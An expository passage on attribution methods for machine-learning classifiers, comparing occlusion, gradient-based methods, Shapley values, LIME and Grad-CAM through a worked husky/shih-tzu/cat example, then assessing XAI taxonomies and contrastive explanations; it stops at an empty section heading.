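# Classifying attribution methods by their design choices

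## What an attribution method does and where its design choices lie

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to that output. The parts might be pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph that the model labels "husky", or words in a film review that it labels "negative". A positive score marks evidence for the output, and a negative score marks evidence against it. Some methods instead score training examples or components inside the model, but scoring inputs is the simplest case.

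Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods since the early 2010s. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists applications to image classifiers, image generators and large language models, for purposes ranging from debugging a model to relating a molecule's structure to its activity. It also shows the results of nine popular methods on the same photograph of a bird. The results differ a great deal, and there is no known correct answer to compare them with.

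When the nine results disagree, one can check whether they answer the same question before looking for the best method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to modelling choices within each method that its users rarely see. A classification by design choices presents each of these choices separately.

### Classifiers, features and scores

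A classifier takes an input x, which consists of d numbers x₁, …, x_d, and computes one raw score for each class on its list. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, so a further function, the softmax, turns the whole set into probabilities. For class c with logit z_c, and with the sum running over all classes k,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division.

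The features are the numbers x₁, …, x_d, and f(x) is the quantity to explain, usually the logit of one class. An attribution method returns one score φᵢ for each feature i. When the features are pixels, one can overlay the scores on the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed an early one in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to highlight the areas of an image that distinguish a given class from others.

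Most methods also need a baseline, an input x′ that stands for "feature absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this by noting that people ordinarily assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition models, they suggest an all-black image. Given a baseline, one can require the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and several standard methods have it by construction.

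### Six standard methods

Occlusion is the most literal of the six: cover something up and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) and monitored the classifier's output, to find out whether the model was locating the object or just using its surroundings. For a single feature,

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value).

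Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals, only a new run of the model for each feature or patch. The result also depends on the size of the patch. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) tried grey squares of several sizes on one image, and only the larger squares produced attributions focused on the main subject.

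Gradient times input replaces the many runs with one backward pass, a computation that works from the output back to the input and yields every slope at once. The slope ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes by a tiny amount, and the score is

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to debug a prediction. In a deep network, the slope at one point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

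Integrated Gradients is their repair. It averages the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the line, computes the gradients at each step, averages them, and multiplies by the distance travelled. On the flat-topped function, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

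Shapley values come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a team of players earns together. Treat the features as players who join in a random order, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Each newcomer receives the change in v at the moment of joining. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

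φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over every set S that leaves out i.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Computing the values exactly requires v for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the approach its usual name, SHAP, and introduced faster ways to estimate the values. Their v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

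LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for any classifier, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one near the input. A program switches off various subsets of the features and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimises

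Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the sampled masks z,

where x_z is the altered input, π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. The fitted coefficients are the scores. For images, LIME's features are superpixels, small patches that it switches off by filling them with the average of neighbouring pixels.

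Grad-CAM works in the interior of a convolutional network, the kind that slides small filters over an image. Each filter k in a layer produces a feature map Aᵏ, a coarse grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a generalisation of an earlier one, CAM, to any architecture based on such a network. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each map to get a weight wₖ, and then combines the maps:

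score at position (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aᵏ(i, j)),

where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A program stretches the coarse grid to the size of the image. The result marks regions, with no claim that the scores add up to the change in the logit.

### The dog example

These formulas are easier to compare on a classifier small enough to work through by hand than on a network with millions of weights. The example here is an invented classifier with the classes husky, shih-tzu and cat. Its features are a snout, a facial mask (the husky's markings) and pointed ears, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each logit is a weighted sum of the three features. The input has all three, (1, 1, 1), and the baseline has none, (0, 0, 0).

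| Class | Weight on snout | Weight on facial mask | Weight on pointed ears | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.909 |
| Shih-tzu | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Cat | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.045 |

At the baseline all three logits are 0 and every class has a probability of one third.

One way to answer "why husky?" is to explain the husky logit. Its slope with respect to the snout is 2 for every input, so gradient times input gives 2 × 1 = 2. Integrated Gradients averages this slope along the line from the baseline to the input and also gives 2. The Shapley value averages the change in the logit when the snout is added to each possible set of the other features. The logit goes from 0 to 2 if neither the mask nor the ears are present, from 1 to 3 if only one of them is, and from 2 to 4 if both are. The change is always 2, so the average is 2. The same reasoning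 gives 1 for the mask and 1 for the ears. All three methods return (2, 1, 1), which is the row of weights, and the scores sum to 4, the rise in the logit from the baseline.

Occlusion gives the same result, because removing the snout lowers the logit from 4 to 2. LIME without its penalty term does too, because a linear model fits a linear logit exactly. Grad-CAM does not apply here because the model has no convolutional layer.

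The methods agree on a linear model because each feature contributes its weight times its difference from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), regardless of the other features' values. Ancona and colleagues prove this agreement for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two other methods, all with a zero baseline. Lundberg and Lee give the matching formula for Shapley values, using each feature's average value as the baseline and assuming the features are independent.

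The agreement goes as soon as the quantity to explain is no longer linear. If one explains the husky probability in place of the husky logit, the softmax bends everything, and the same classifier yields four sets of scores:

| Method, applied to the husky probability | Snout | Facial mask | Pointed ears | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
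| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

(The sums use unrounded scores.) The probability actually rises by 0.58, from one third to 0.909. Gradient times input depends only on the slope at the input, where the probability is already close to its maximum and the curve is nearly flat. Occlusion measures three separate drops from the probability at the full input, and counts some of the same change more than once. The other two methods account for the full change from the baseline, though they follow different paths to the input.

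This complication never arises with logits, or with sums and differences of logits. Any change in the dog example's scores then comes from a change in the question, not in the algorithm.

### Sorting by algorithm and sorting by design choice

Most classifications group attribution methods by how they compute scores. An early one, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), defines three classes by both goal and algorithm: methods that modify the input, "deconvolutional" methods, and methods that reconstruct an input. Ancona and colleagues divide the field into perturbation methods, which change the input and run the model again, and backpropagation methods, which work backwards from the output. Researchers often split the second group into gradient methods and propagation methods. Gradient methods use ordinary derivatives. Propagation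 methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, pass the output back through the network layer by layer and divide it up at each unit by a special rule. Deng and colleagues distinguish seven families, each with its own equation.

Classifying attribution methods by their design choices helps an engineer choose between them. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can use occlusion or LIME, but not methods that need gradients. If gradients are available and the engineer needs a thousand explanations quickly, they will prefer a method that takes one backward pass per explanation to one that takes a thousand forward passes.

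Sorting attribution methods by algorithm is a poor guide to what their scores mean, though. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP, in its common form with a small stabilising constant, is equivalent to gradient times input with the slope at every nonlinear unit replaced by the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU unit, both quantities are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the two methods give identical scores, even though sorting by algorithm classes LRP as a propagation method and gradient times input as a gradient method.

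LIME and Shapley values are similarly related, although one is a regression on altered inputs and the other an average over orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and picks the right weights π(z). With three features, as in the dog example, those weights are one third for each of the six partly masked inputs and infinite for the complete input and the empty one. The infinite weights force the fit to match the model at those two inputs. LIME's original weights are a rule of thumb and do not give the Shapley values.

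When Deng and colleagues regroup the methods by the formulas that later authors derived for them, the new families overlap. Shapley values belong to five of the seven families, and Integrated Gradients belongs to four.

The opposite case, one algorithm behind several questions, is easier to miss. Ancona and colleagues imagine a linear model of a person's capital in ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The raw gradient is (1.05, 10). It tells the investor where to put the next dollar, which is the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, and it tells the investor which holding produced the money, which is the first. One backward pass supplies both, and the rankings are opposite. (The dog example hides the difference, because every feature that is present equals 1.)

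Changing the baseline has a similar effect. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs between the baseline and the input. They consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison. The choice of class also changes the question. In the dog example, the facial mask's attribution changes from +1 to −1 when Integrated Gradients is applied to the shih-tzu logit.

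A saliency map does not show which question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture. The map may help explain why the animal is classified as a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is classified as a dog rather than a cat.

A classification by design choice records the settings that determine what a score means. If two methods have the same settings, their scores mean the same thing, even if they are computed differently. An algorithm that runs under several settings gets several entries. Sarpong and Commey divide the settings into five choices, while Deng and colleagues report a scheme in which three choices are enough to distinguish 26 published methods.

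Attribution methods differ mainly along several design axes. The reference frame is whether the explanation concerns a class by itself ("why husky?") or against a named alternative ("why husky rather than shih-tzu?"). The baseline is whatever replaces an absent feature, such as zeros, an average input or a blurred copy of the image. Class granularity is whether the explanation concerns a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dog. Elisha and colleagues combine it with the reference frame in their Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy. The feature unit is the piece of input that receives a score, from a pixel up to a region, a sentence or a concept. Scope is whether the explanation covers one prediction, a set of them or the whole model.

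The summary rule, finally, turns the effects of removing many combinations of features into one score per feature, and here the choice of algorithm affects the scores again. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it limits the result. Shapley values give each feature ½ because neither raises the output without the other. The class, baseline and features are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the summary rule. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

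## What makes a classification of methods sound

The six design axes come from several papers, so two axes could record the same fact, or a method could have no place on one of them. Researchers who build taxonomies in other fields have run into both problems and worked out tests for them.

### Four tests

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions (axes), each with two or more characteristics (options), such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. This definition is widely used, and *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) still cites the paper's method as influential.

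A sound classification gives every method exactly one place on each axis. This requires both coverage, meaning at least one place, and exclusivity, meaning at most one. The common division into perturbation and backpropagation methods has trouble with both. Some methods simply display a language model's attention weights, which set how much each word's representation draws on every other word's. These methods fit neither category, because they don't alter the input or work backwards from the output. Integrated Gradients arguably fits both, because it runs the model on a series of altered inputs and computes a gradient at each one.

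Independence requires that no axis follows from another. Suppose one axis records whether a method needs gradients, and another whether it is a perturbation or a backpropagation method. Among the six standard methods, the three perturbation methods (occlusion, LIME and Shapley values) don't need gradients, and the three backpropagation methods (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) do. The two axes therefore sort the methods into two groups instead of the four that independent yes-or-no axes would give, so the second axis adds nothing. Such axes still satisfy Nickerson and colleagues' definition, because every method has exactly one place on each.

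A cell in the grid may be empty because the definitions of two axes rule out any method that would fill it, which makes the axes dependent, or only because nobody has built such a method yet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods by three axes that it calls independent: stage (intrinsic or post hoc), type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope (local or global). Most methods in that field are post hoc, model-specific and local, which is not a flaw in the classification. But stage and type are dependent, because an intrinsic explanation is part of the model's own computation, while a model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. No method can be both, so two of the eight cells must stay empty. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) warns that one of its four axes, methodology, is closely intertwined with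 the others.

The last test is informativeness. If you know which cell a method belongs to, you should be able to infer something about the method that you have not checked. Nickerson and colleagues discuss this condition, which they take from Parsons and Wand, but they do not require it, and they contend that even the Linnaean taxonomy of living things does not meet it. It seems a fair demand for attribution methods, because a user who looks up a method wants to know what its scores mean. Sarpong and Commey partly meet it with a matrix that sets methods against axioms. For instance, any method that integrates a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, so nobody needs to check each new path.

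### Ten taxonomies and their faults

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten taxonomies of explanation methods and found faults in all of them. He sorted the faults into incompleteness, inconsistency and redundancy, which correspond roughly to failures of coverage, exclusivity and independence.

The taxonomy that Carvalho and colleagues published in 2019 has a redundant axis. One of its four axes separates intrinsic from post-hoc methods, and another separates pre-model, in-model and post-model methods. As Søgaard points out, "in-model" means the same as intrinsic, and "post-model" the same as post-hoc. The only new category is "pre-model", which covers ways of analysing the data before any model exists. These have no place on the other axes, but arguably they do not explain a model at all, so the axis could be removed without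 loss.

Kotonya and Toni's 2020 taxonomy has a single axis with three options: explanations based on attention, explanations as rule discovery, and explanations as summarisation. Attention is a part of the model, whereas rules and summaries are forms of explanation, so a method that extracts rules from attention weights fits two options. The taxonomy also has no option for methods that read a network's gates, the units that control how much information passes through. Separate axes for the part of the model and the form of the explanation would remove the overlap, but the first axis would still need an option for gates.

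Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Every gradient-based method in Das and Rad's taxonomy is post-hoc, which Søgaard counts as a redundancy. But he allows that methods outside their survey might fill the empty cells. In that case, the axes are independent and the survey just covers the methods unevenly.

He also rejects the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, although most of the ten taxonomies use it. "Post-hoc" means after the prediction for a method that explains one prediction, but after training for a method that learns something about the whole model. The boundary is also unclear. A probing classifier is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to find out what information the activations carry. If researchers train it alongside the model during the last round of training, it is hard to say whether it is intrinsic or post-hoc.

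Taxonomies also differ in how they classify the same method. Søgaard found only six methods that more than one survey had classified, and the surveys classified four of them inconsistently: LRP, LIME, influence functions (which trace a prediction back to training examples) and TCAV (which measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes). For instance, most surveys classify LIME as local, but Das and Rad classify it as both local and global.

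Six methods make a small sample, but Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found the same pattern in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. McDermid and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller roughly reverse this, putting Integrated Gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. Some of the disagreement is only about words. LIME appears as a "surrogate model", as "explanation by simplification" and as "feature importance", but Speith notes that the first two names refer to the same category.

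### Local or global, forward or backward

Søgaard's taxonomy has two axes, each based on whether a method contains a certain kind of step. A method is global if it has at least one inductive step, which fits parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of data, and local otherwise. A method is backward if it has at least one backward step, which passes gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and forward otherwise. Axes of this kind put every method in exactly one class, provided that the definition settles every case.

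| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, LIME | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Global | Probing classifiers, clustering of internal representations | Gradient-based pruning of weights |

Most authors call a method global if it describes the whole model. Søgaard uses the word differently because averaging any local method's scores over a dataset also produces a description of the whole model.

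He draws six observations from the scheme:

- Local backward methods always produce attributions. (He calls this empirical.)
- Only forward methods serve to analyse a single prediction layer by layer. (This is also empirical.)
- Any local method can characterise a model globally if one aggregates its results over a representative sample.
- Only global methods can be unfaithful to the model.
- Global methods are faithful at best to within their expected fitting error, and only on data from the same distribution as their sample.
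- No method in one cell can be equivalent to a method in another.

If these hold, one could rule out a whole kind of failure just by knowing a method's cell in the taxonomy, which few other taxonomies allow.

Grad-CAM is local and backward, but its weights belong to filters inside the network. This is a problem for Søgaard's claim that local backward methods produce scores only at the input. TCAV shows that the scheme is not always easy to apply, even for Søgaard. It fits a linear classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, then uses gradients to measure how the class's logit changes along that direction. The gradients make it backward by definition, and Søgaard's table lists it as backward, but a footnote lists concept activation among the forward methods.

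LIME is the hardest method to classify. Fitting its linear model is an inductive step, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of one. Yet he lists LIME as local, and so do most people. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) does too. He remarks that global methods typically need a representative sample of data, while local methods work on a single input, which may explain why he calls LIME local. LIME needs only one input from the user and makes the altered copies itself. One could therefore amend the definition to call a method global only if it fits parameters to a sample that has to represent the data.

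Either definition of a global method contradicts one of his observations. If any fitting makes a method global, then LIME is global, while Shapley values, which average differences without fitting anything, are local. But Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME with the right weights returns exactly the Shapley values, so methods in two different cells can be equivalent after all. If only the need for representative data makes a method global, then LIME is local, but its linear model can fit badly, so a local method can be unfaithful.

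The dog example shows such a misfit. We can fit a linear model, with equal weights and no penalty, to the husky probabilities for all eight combinations of the three features. When only the snout is present, this model predicts 0.59, but the classifier gives 0.49.

The claim about equivalence has a more general weakness, because two methods can reach the same number by different steps. A backward pass through the dog classifier computes a slope of 2 for the husky logit with respect to the snout. Someone without access to gradients could raise the snout value from 1 to 1.1, run the model again and see the logit rise by 0.2, which also gives a slope of 2. The cells therefore cannot rule out an equivalence, though they may still help researchers decide where to look first.

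Søgaard's claim about faithfulness departs most from common usage. Researchers routinely ask whether gradients or Integrated Gradients are faithful, meaning whether the scores reflect what the model relies on. Søgaard uses the word more narrowly, for a method whose fitted part imitates the model without error. On his account, local methods read quantities off the model rather than imitating it, and the only possible error is that people misinterpret those quantities.

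This reply is partly right. On the flat-topped function from the previous section, the slope at x = 2 is zero, and the mistake is to take that zero as the feature's share of the output. But the definition is too permissive to help someone choose a method. Under it, a program that assigned every feature a random score could not be unfaithful, because it would not fit anything.

Speith treats fidelity, his word for the same concern, as a matter of degree. He thinks the problem is worst for model-agnostic methods, which ignore the model's internals, and suggests that fidelity could be a separate axis. But it would be hard to give each method a single value on that axis. For example, the slope at x = 2 is a faithful answer to "what would a small change do?" but not to "what produced this output?". Faithfulness in the ordinary sense depends on the question as well as the method, so neither a cell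 in Søgaard's grid nor a separate axis can determine it.

### Merging the taxonomies

Speith traces much of the confusion to authors classifying different things. Some classify methods by how they work, such as whether they perturb inputs. Others classify them by what they produce, such as feature scores, a simpler surrogate model or examples. A third group uses several conceptual axes, usually stage, scope and whether a method is model-agnostic. Mixed taxonomies put all these kinds of categories on one level. Speith trusts them least, because LIME could plausibly go under all four of their usual lowest-level categories (simplification, feature relevance, visual and local).

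His first remedy is to merge the taxonomies. He keeps the conceptual axes and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output. Only post-hoc methods are classified by whether they are model-agnostic, which avoids the impossible cells in the pathology taxonomy. But he gives up exclusivity on many axes. LIME, for example, counts both as a surrogate model and as a source of feature scores. Replacing such an axis with several yes-or-no axes ("does it build a surrogate?", "does it score features?") could restore exclusivity but would make the list longer.

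The second remedy is a searchable database, since a taxonomy is of little practical use until someone has classified many methods with it. The third is a decision tree that leads a user to a suitable method through a series of questions. The first question might be whether the system already exists or is still to be designed. The idea comes from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya et al., 2019), which organises methods by the questions a developer might ask. Its tree never repeats a question, but Speith would allow repeats so that one method can meet several needs.

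The database and the tree help people find a method, but both depend on the classification behind them. If two experts disagree about whether Integrated Gradients is a perturbation method, the database has to record one answer or both.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) attempted a much larger merger in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. They searched the literature from 2010 to 2021, analysed more than 70 surveys, described over 50 of them in detail and combined terms that meant the same thing. Their tree follows the steps of building an explanation system. It starts with the problem, which covers the task and how interpretable the model already is. It then describes the explainer by its input, its output, how users can interact with it and any formal constraints. It ends with metrics, some of which need human judges or a complete working system. They used the tree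 to categorise more than 50 example methods.

Schwalbe and Finzel call their taxonomy complete with respect to the existing literature. Nickerson and colleagues note that "comprehensive" can mean either that a taxonomy has a place for every known object, which is coverage, or that it includes every dimension of interest. A survey of surveys like Schwalbe and Finzel's aims at the second. It can collect every distinction that earlier authors thought worth making, but the merged taxonomy will lack any distinction they all missed. It will also inherit any dependence between the earlier authors' axes unless someone checks for it.

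### A few axes or a full catalogue

A longer list of axes captures more differences, but the number of cells grows exponentially. Five independent yes-or-no axes define 32 cells, and thirty define more than a billion. Sokol and Flach have proposed over thirty dimensions for describing explanation methods, and Speith objects that a reader loses the overview. Worse, almost every method would have a cell to itself, so you could learn nothing from a method's cell except what you already had to know to put it there.

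A classification with too few axes can group together methods that should be kept apart. Søgaard's grid puts raw gradients and Integrated Gradients in the same cell, although the two can be used to answer different questions, as in the investment example from the previous section. Nickerson and colleagues want a taxonomy to be concise, but also robust, which means it has enough dimensions to tell the objects apart. They accept that these two aims can conflict.

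Whether full coverage or independent axes matter more depends on what the taxonomy is for. Unterkalmsteiner and Adbeen (2023), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, propose measurements for comparing taxonomies and found them useful for deciding which one suits a given purpose. An engineer writing requirements for a medical device has good reason to prefer a full catalogue, because overlooking a property can be expensive, while redundant entries only take some time to read. A few independent axes are better for someone who wants to know why two saliency maps disagree, because each axis isolates one possible cause.

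The six design axes are meant for this second use, but they need some changes to pass the tests. For example, Grad-CAM has no baseline, so the baseline axis needs a "none" option. Showing that the axes are independent is harder, especially for reference frame and class granularity, since both concern the class that the explanation is about.

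## The comparison class: why this answer, or why this rather than that

An explanation's reference frame, which is distinct from its class granularity, can be pointwise or contrastive. A pointwise explanation answers "why husky?", while a contrastive one answers "why husky rather than shih-tzu?", with the shih-tzu as its foil. Elisha and colleagues list Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients as pointwise methods, but both can also produce contrastive maps, so the reference frame depends on how a method is used.

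### Fact and foil

The distinction comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete without a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, and the right answer depends on which is meant.

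In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, Peter Lipton calls P the "fact" and Q the "foil" in the question "Why P rather than Q?" He argues that an answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. In his example, his three-year-old son threw his food on the floor and explained that he was full. This may explain why the boy threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

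Tim Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made these ideas familiar to AI researchers. Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, summarise two of its points. People rarely ask "why P?" in isolation, and they often leave the foil unstated because the listener can infer it from tone or background knowledge. They also take from Lipton the point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer. A spout may be enough to explain why a vessel is a teapot rather than a vase, although it doesn't fully explain why the vessel is a teapot. (Whether contrastive saliency maps actually help people is a matter for user studies.)

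An attribution program can't infer the foil from someone's tone of voice, so the user or the designer has to choose it.

### Attributing the difference of two logits

By Lipton's condition, a feature that supports both classes equally should drop out of a contrastive explanation. The usual way to achieve this is to keep the attribution method and change the quantity it explains. For a target class t and a foil s, a pointwise explanation takes f(x) = z_t(x), and a contrastive one takes

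f(x) = z_t(x) − z_s(x).

The logit difference z_t − z_s equals ln(p_t / p_s), because the softmax denominators cancel in the ratio. The contrastive map therefore divides up the log odds of class t against class s. In the dog example, the husky logit exceeds the shih-tzu logit by 3, so the probability of husky is e³, or about 20, times that of shih-tzu (0.909 against 0.045).

| Question | Snout | Facial mask | Pointed ears | Sum |
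|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Why husky rather than shih-tzu? | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Why husky rather than cat? | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The snout is the top feature for the pointwise question, but it adds 2 to both the husky and shih-tzu logits, so it doesn't help to tell the two dogs apart. It is the best evidence for husky over cat. The ears are evidence for husky taken alone, but evidence against husky when the alternative is cat, because they add only 1 to the husky logit and 2 to the cat logit.

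Grad-CAM needs one more change. If wₖᵗ is its usual weight for filter k when it explains class t, the contrastive map uses the difference of two such weights:

score at position (i, j) = Σₖ (wₖᵗ − wₖˢ) × Aᵏ(i, j).

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, drop the ReLU at the end of the ordinary formula because they treat negative areas as contrastive features. In a map of "husky rather than cat", a negative region favours the cat, which is half of what the user asked about. Applying the ReLU to each class's map before subtracting would also give wrong values. Suppose a region scores −1 for the husky and −3 for the cat. It counts against both classes, but less against the husky, so its contrastive score should be −1 − (−3) = 2. Applying the ReLU first would turn both scores, and therefore their difference, into zero.

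AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describe another construction, Contrast-CAM, which backpropagates a loss between the predicted class and the foil. If the loss is cross-entropy with the foil as the label, −ln p_s, its slope in the dog example is (−0.14, 1.86, 1.00) for the shih-tzu, close to the (0, 2, 1) in the table. The two are close only because the husky has most of the probability. The loss depends on every class, while a difference of logits depends on only two, whatever the probabilities are.

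### What the subtraction adds

A method is linear in the output if its explanation of a sum or difference of two outputs is the sum or difference of their explanations. For any such method, the contrastive map is one pointwise map minus the other. For example, the middle row of the table is the husky weights minus the shih-tzu weights, (2, 1, 1) − (2, −1, 0). Derivatives, averages and differences all preserve subtraction, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are linear, provided that the baseline is the same for both classes. LIME without its penalty and Grad-CAM without its ReLU are also linear.

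The contrast can then be computed from the two pointwise maps, without measuring the model again. It is still worth computing because people are bad at subtracting heat maps by eye, especially when a program has stretched each map to its own colour scale. Two maps that both highlight the snout look the same, and readers can't see the small differences that decide between the classes. But subtraction also loses information, because a score of 0 for the snout could mean that it matters a great deal to both classes or that it matters to neither.

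Common steps such as applying a ReLU or taking absolute values break the rule that a contrastive score is the difference between the two class scores. The facial mask scores 1 for the husky and −1 for the shih-tzu, so its contrastive score is 2. If we take absolute values first, the difference is 0, and the map loses the best evidence in the picture. A LIME penalty that sets small coefficients to zero can also break the rule, because it may keep different features for the two classes.

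Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid's own method compares lists of concepts instead of using subtraction. Given a photograph of a teapot, for example, it finds the most similar photograph of a vase, lists the concepts that the network used for each, and deletes those on both lists. This removes neutral concepts, but also any shared concept that matters far more to one class than to the other. The foil is also another image rather than another class for the same image.

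### Explaining a probability is already contrastive

The line between the two kinds of explanation looks sharp as long as one explains logits. It blurs with probabilities, because raising one class's probability lowers the total for the others. The slope of the log-probability of class t is

∇ ln p_t = ∇z_t − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ = Σ p_s (∇z_t − ∇z_s), where the last sum is over every class s other than t.

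Each term in the last sum is a contrast with one foil, weighted by that foil's probability. For the husky this gives 0.045 × (0, 2, 1) + 0.045 × (3, 1, −1) = (0.136, 0.136, 0). The ears cancel because they favour the husky over the shih-tzu by as much as they favour the cat over the husky. The answer to "why is the husky probability so high?" therefore compares the husky with every other class, even though the person asking named no foil.

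Wang and Wang turn this into a method, the weighted contrast. They take the pointwise explanation of the target and subtract a weighted average of the explanations of all the other classes:

φ(weighted) = φ(z_t) − Σ αₛ φ(z_s), where αₛ = p_s / (1 − p_t).

The weights sum to one. In the dog example each is ½, and the weighted contrast is (1.5, 1.5, 0). Multiplying it by p_t(1 − p_t), which is 0.082 here, gives (0.12, 0.12, 0), the gradient of the husky probability. Wang and Wang prove that this proportionality holds for gradient methods in general and extend it to Grad-CAM without its ReLU. In practice, one backward pass from the probability is enough, so there is no need to compute an explanation for each class. The weighted contrast is also the exact gradient of ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)), the log-odds of the husky against everything else, so its foil is a group of classes.

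A binary classifier for "husky or not" often has a single logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. That logit is already the log-odds between the two answers, so any explanation of it is contrastive. Wang and Wang show that this logit corresponds to the difference of logits in a two-class softmax model.

This makes it hard to classify a method by its name. Wang and Wang describe Integrated Gradients as a method for explaining probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually output logits, so popular toolkits apply it to those. The method is therefore contrastive in its original form and pointwise in the toolkits. An entry on the reference-frame axis should record both the output and the foil, which may be none, one named class, or all the other classes weighted by their probability.

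### The case against pointwise logit maps

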